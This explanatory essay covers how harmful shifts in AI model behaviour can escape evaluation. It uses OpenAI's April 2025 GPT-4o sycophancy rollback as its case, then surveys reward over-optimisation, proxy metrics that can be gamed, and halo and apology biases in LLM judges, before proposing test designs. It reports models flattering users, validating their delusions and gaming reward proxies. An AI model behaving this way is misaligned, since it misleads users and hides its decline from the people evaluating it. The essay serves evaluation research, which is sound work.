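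## How can a harmful shift go unnoticed, and how can it be measured?

A developer can notice a decline only in behaviour that somebody measures. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, after good results on most of its tests. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. None of its pre-release evaluations had been designed to detect sycophancy.

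### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains each model update on several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its Model Spec and whether users like them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), the April update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

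Each change had looked beneficial on its own. An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose a candid reply scores 1.0 higher in total reward than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.4. If the reference policy gives the two replies equally often and β = 0.1, any one change leaves a lead of 0.6, and the trained policy gives the flattering reply to about one user in 400, which a test could easily miss. With all three changes, the flattering reply scores 0.2 higher than the candid one, and the policy gives it to 88% of users.

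The new model generally did well on OpenAI's fixed test sets. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with those of users on the old version. The users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the model had just been trained on.

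The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and published no ablation (training runs that each leave out one change), so the thumbs signal is a plausible but unestablished cause. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Later reporting fits that account. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a version labelled "HH" won the A/B tests because users came back more often, and the team in charge of the model's tone warned against releasing it.

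OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems of personality, reliability or deception block a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative. Its later documents show that it has done some of this. The *GPT-5 System Card* lists reduced sycophancy among the model's advances. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update on 3 October cut responses that fell short in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80%. For that launch, OpenAI created new evaluation sets, including one for emotional reliance, and compared the new model with the 15 August version. These tests can reveal a problem in a finished model, but not which reward signal caused it.

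### How a score can rise while quality falls

A thumbs-up is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality a developer wants. A proxy can be accurate for most answers and still mislead in training, because training favours the highest-scoring answers, including those whose quality it overstates.

When a user makes a factual mistake, the policy can correct them bluntly, correct them tactfully or agree with them. In a hypothetical example, users rate these replies 0, 0.8 and 1.0 respectively, while their real usefulness is 0.4, 1.0 and 0. Training on the ratings alone changes the policy as follows.

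| Total step size t | Blunt correction | Tactful correction | Agreement | Average rating | Average usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 18% | 2% | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 13% | 70% | 17% | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0% | 55% | 45% | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0% | 14% | 86% | 0.97 | 0.14 |

The rating keeps rising, while usefulness peaks and then collapses. Usefulness has no weight in the total reward, so by the covariance law it rises only while its covariance with the ratings is positive. At first, the main difference in ratings is between blunt and tactful corrections, and the tactful ones are both rated higher and more useful. Once the blunt corrections have gone, only tactful corrections and agreement remain. Agreement is rated higher but is less useful, so usefulness falls.

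In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges. They trained a second reward model on its labels and optimised against the second model. Pushing the second model's score too high can lower the gold-standard score, an effect called over-optimisation.

Human judges don't always notice a harmful shift. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) cites earlier work in which RLHF made incorrect answers more convincing, so people who rate those answers may make the same mistake as the reward model.

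### With several rewards, the turning point moves

If the example also includes an accuracy reward, worth 1 for either correction and 0 for agreement, the outcome depends on that reward's weight. With a weight of 0.3, the tactful correction has the highest total, 1.1 against 1.0 for agreement, and the policy settles on it. With a weight of 0.1, agreement leads by 1.0 to 0.9, and the policy eventually settles on agreement. The user ratings are the same in both cases. A feedback signal that is harmless alongside a strong accuracy reward can therefore become harmful when the accuracy reward weakens, which is the kind of interaction OpenAI suspected.

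Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, found that the rewards' turning points depend on one another in a real but very small system. They trained GPT-2, a 2019 model with at most 1.5 billion parameters, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the wording matched the line a person had written. The other measured whether the line had the same intent, such as asking a question. In place of human judgement, they used an average of other automatic measures of wording and variety.

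The researchers first trained policies on each of the two rewards alone, without a KL penalty, and averaged the results over five seeds. In both cases the evaluation score rose and then fell. They call the reward value where the score peaked the proxy point. They then fitted a surface to the evaluation scores as a function of both rewards, and its highest point didn't match the two separate proxy points. That maximum is an estimate, since no single run reached it and the data came from policies trained on one reward at a time.

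A further experiment supports the estimate. The researchers trained policies to stay as close as possible to the original model while bringing each reward to a target value. The weights on the rewards could become negative, so the method could also lower a reward that had overshot its target. Targets taken from the surface worked better than the two separate proxy points, and raising or lowering the targets by 10% made the results worse. But the researchers used the same measures to set the targets and to judge the results, so the experiment doesn't show that people would prefer the text.

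Stopping training early is a common defence against over-optimisation, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes indicators for deciding when to stop. When a model is trained on several rewards, one stopping time may not suit them all. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on conciseness and clarity separately. Conciseness peaked around step 165, and clarity only after step 240.

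### A clarity score that looks for step words

Their clarity reward is a proxy that is easy to satisfy. A solution to a mathematics problem scored 1 if it contained explicit reasoning steps, which the rule detected from words such as "first", "second" and "third". A muddled solution could therefore score 1 by including such words, while a clear solution without them could score 0.

Lu and colleagues also used this rule to report clarity on the test set. Under GRPO with fixed weights, average clarity was between 0.935 and 0.970, and one REINFORCE setup reached 1.000. For Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, clarity quickly approached its maximum and hardly varied afterwards. Once nearly every response receives the point, the score can't show further improvement, and explanations could become harder to follow without lowering it.

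Step words may still accompany careful working in this model. A policy trained only on accuracy and one trained only on clarity remained similar to each other, while one trained only on conciseness moved away from both. To find out whether the explanations became clearer, researchers would have to test readers, for instance by asking them to find the faulty step in a wrong solution.

### When a judge lets one quality colour another

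Because human ratings are slow and expensive, developers often have another language model score the responses. Such a judge may let its impression of one quality affect its score for another, which psychologists call a halo effect when people do it. If h is the size of the leak from warmth into accuracy, then

measured change in accuracy = true change in accuracy + h × true change in warmth.

If training raises warmth by 1.0 and lowers accuracy by 0.2, the judge's accuracy score does not change when h = 0.2.

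A leak can also make training appear to have a helpful side effect when it has none. In Ali and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o-mini scored both toxicity and emotional awareness. If it gave less toxic replies higher scores for emotional awareness just because they were less toxic, a leak of 0.28 would account for the whole gain in emotional awareness from training on toxicity alone.

Early evidence suggested that large leaks were common. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) analysed 12,000 GPT-4o judgements and found that scores for correctness, completeness and style mostly moved together, while safety scores were nearly separate. The review *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) concluded that AI judges often conflate qualities such as fluency and relevance. But correlated scores don't prove a halo effect, because a correct answer may really be more complete.

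To measure halo, Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, first estimated the score each essay should get, given its overall quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of each criterion. The judge's error is the difference between its actual score and this estimate, and halo is the average correlation between errors on different criteria. Twelve judges scored 977 Portuguese exam essays on five criteria, and their halo ranged from 0.15 to 0.49, with a mean of 0.26. On two sets of English essays that trained people had also scored, no judge's halo was higher than the larger of the two human raters' values. Sunkavalli treats the comparison with people as unresolved because an earlier version of it gave the opposite result. The advice to ask about each criterion in a separate call is firmer. Doing so cut the median halo of six cheaper judges from 0.31 to 0.16.

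The other criteria in a prompt can also change a judge's verdict. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared judges' verdicts on medical answers when they saw one criterion at a time and when they saw up to ten together. For Qwen3-32B, 88.7% of individual verdicts matched between the two conditions, but only 36% of answers had every verdict match. Scattered disagreements would produce a similar figure, since ten verdicts that each independently had an 88.7% chance of matching would all match 30% of the time. The judges agreed with themselves at least 98% of the time on repeated runs, so random variation doesn't explain the changes.

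More recent results are better for LLM judges. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), two judges scored summaries on four criteria. High agreement between a judge's scores on different criteria would mean that it wasn't separating them. The average agreement was 0.10 for Gemma 3 and 0.06 for Qwen 3.5. Experts had a similar value, and crowdworkers separated the criteria far less well. However, the judges grouped the criteria differently from the experts, so the four qualities they separate may not be the same ones the experts do.

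A judge's agreement with human raters also depends on who the raters are. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings of the same summaries by two groups of people. The scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the ratings of three experts, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. A developer who reports that a judge agrees with human raters should therefore say who the raters were.

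A judge can also be consistent without responding to the quality in question. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven judges with small edits. The judges scored 0.945 for keeping their verdict when an edit shouldn't matter, but only 0.319 for responding when it should. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the criterion and left the answer alone, which should always have reversed the verdict. The verdict reversed in only 16.8% of pairs with Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty despite a manual check, but faulty criteria are unlikely to explain so many failures.

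An apology can change a response's safety score without making the response safer, which matters for training because models learn to apologise when they refuse. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 judge models to compare the safety of a response with that of the same response preceded by an apology. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic version by 97 percentage points and GPT-4o by 83, but Command R preferred the original by 49. When the judges compared responses from two different models, adding apologies to one model's responses changed its win rate by at most 15 points. This second test is more realistic, and a change of that size could still be mistaken for a real gain in safety. All 11 judges date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

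### Designing a test for each dimension

The GPT-4o case suggests what a sound test needs. To learn how user feedback affects sycophancy, a developer can compare four policies from one starting model: one with no further training, one trained on the primary reward, one on feedback and one on both. If D is a policy's rate of sycophantic answers, then

interaction = D(both) − D(primary) − D(feedback) + D(untrained).

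The primary reward alone lowers sycophancy from 5% to 4%, and feedback alone raises it from 5% to 9%. Adding these effects to the starting rate predicts 8% for the joint policy. The actual rate is 20%, so the interaction adds 12 points, which testing each change separately could not reveal. An update with three changes would need eight models to cover every combination. A smaller ablation trains three extra models, each without one of the changes, and compares them with the complete update.

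| Part of the test | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Untrained baseline | Blaming or crediting training for behaviour the model already had |
| Single-target controls | Blaming the second target for a decline that the first causes alone |
| Equal data for each target | Mistaking a shortage of examples for a conflict |
| Several seeds | Treating one unusual run as a real effect |
| Held-out measures | Mistaking a higher proxy score for better behaviour |
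| Scores on each dimension over time | Missing a rise and fall between the first and last measurements |
| Dimensions nobody meant to change | Missing harm outside the list of targets |

With equal data, the joint run uses each target's examples as often as the single-target run does. This comparison requires a control with irrelevant examples, which Ali and colleagues' experiment lacked.

The number of seeds determines how small a difference the test can detect. If final accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, using five seeds for each setup gives the difference between two setups a standard error of 1.9 points. A difference smaller than about 4.4 points could easily be due to chance. The comparison should include all the runs. Lu and colleagues repeated their REINFORCE runs three times because the speed of learning varied so much, but reported only the fastest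 to converge. They treated every method the same way, but readers can't see how much the results varied.

A measure stops being held out once it has helped to choose a weight, a target or a stopping point, as happened in Moskovitz and colleagues' experiment. Testing the reward model in advance isn't a substitute for a held-out measure. Kim, Kang and colleagues found in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* that scores on existing reward-model benchmarks correlate only weakly with the performance of the trained policies. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends evaluating the final system with held-out human judgements, hostile prompts and safety tests.

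If an AI judge supplies the scores, the developer should first test it on responses altered in one quality at a time, as Wang and colleagues did with ProbeRM. This gives an estimate of how much a change in one quality affects the judge's scores for the others. The test should include changes that ought to make no difference, such as an added apology. The judge should score each dimension in a separate call, as in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), and its version must not change during training. When Sunkavalli replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 4.6, scores for the same essays fell by 133 points out of 1,000. A developer who changed judges during training could mistake such a fall for a decline in the policy.

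Cross-objective interference involves a fall from a peak, so detecting it takes repeated measurements. However, random error makes the peak look higher than it is. Suppose a model's true score on one dimension stays constant over ten evaluations, each with a random error of 2 points. The highest result will be about 3 points above the true score on average, so the last result will look like a decline. The developer can avoid this by finding the peak with one set of prompts and measuring the fall with another.

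Harm can also build up within a conversation. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared generations of GPT models by scoring each message in the context of all the earlier ones. This can reveal growing dependence that tests of single replies miss.

To choose which dimensions to test beyond the training targets, a developer can start with its own published rules. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, but OpenAI had no release test for it. Testing many dimensions increases the risk of false alarms. If nothing has changed, 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level still have a 64% chance of producing at least one. Any dimension that seems to have shifted therefore needs a second test with new seeds. Rare behaviour needs many prompts, because a test of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of missing something that happens 1% of the time.

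No list will include every quality that training might damage, so people also need time to use the model without a script. When several of them say its behaviour feels wrong, the developer can find a way to measure what they noticed and use it to compare the new model with the old one before release.
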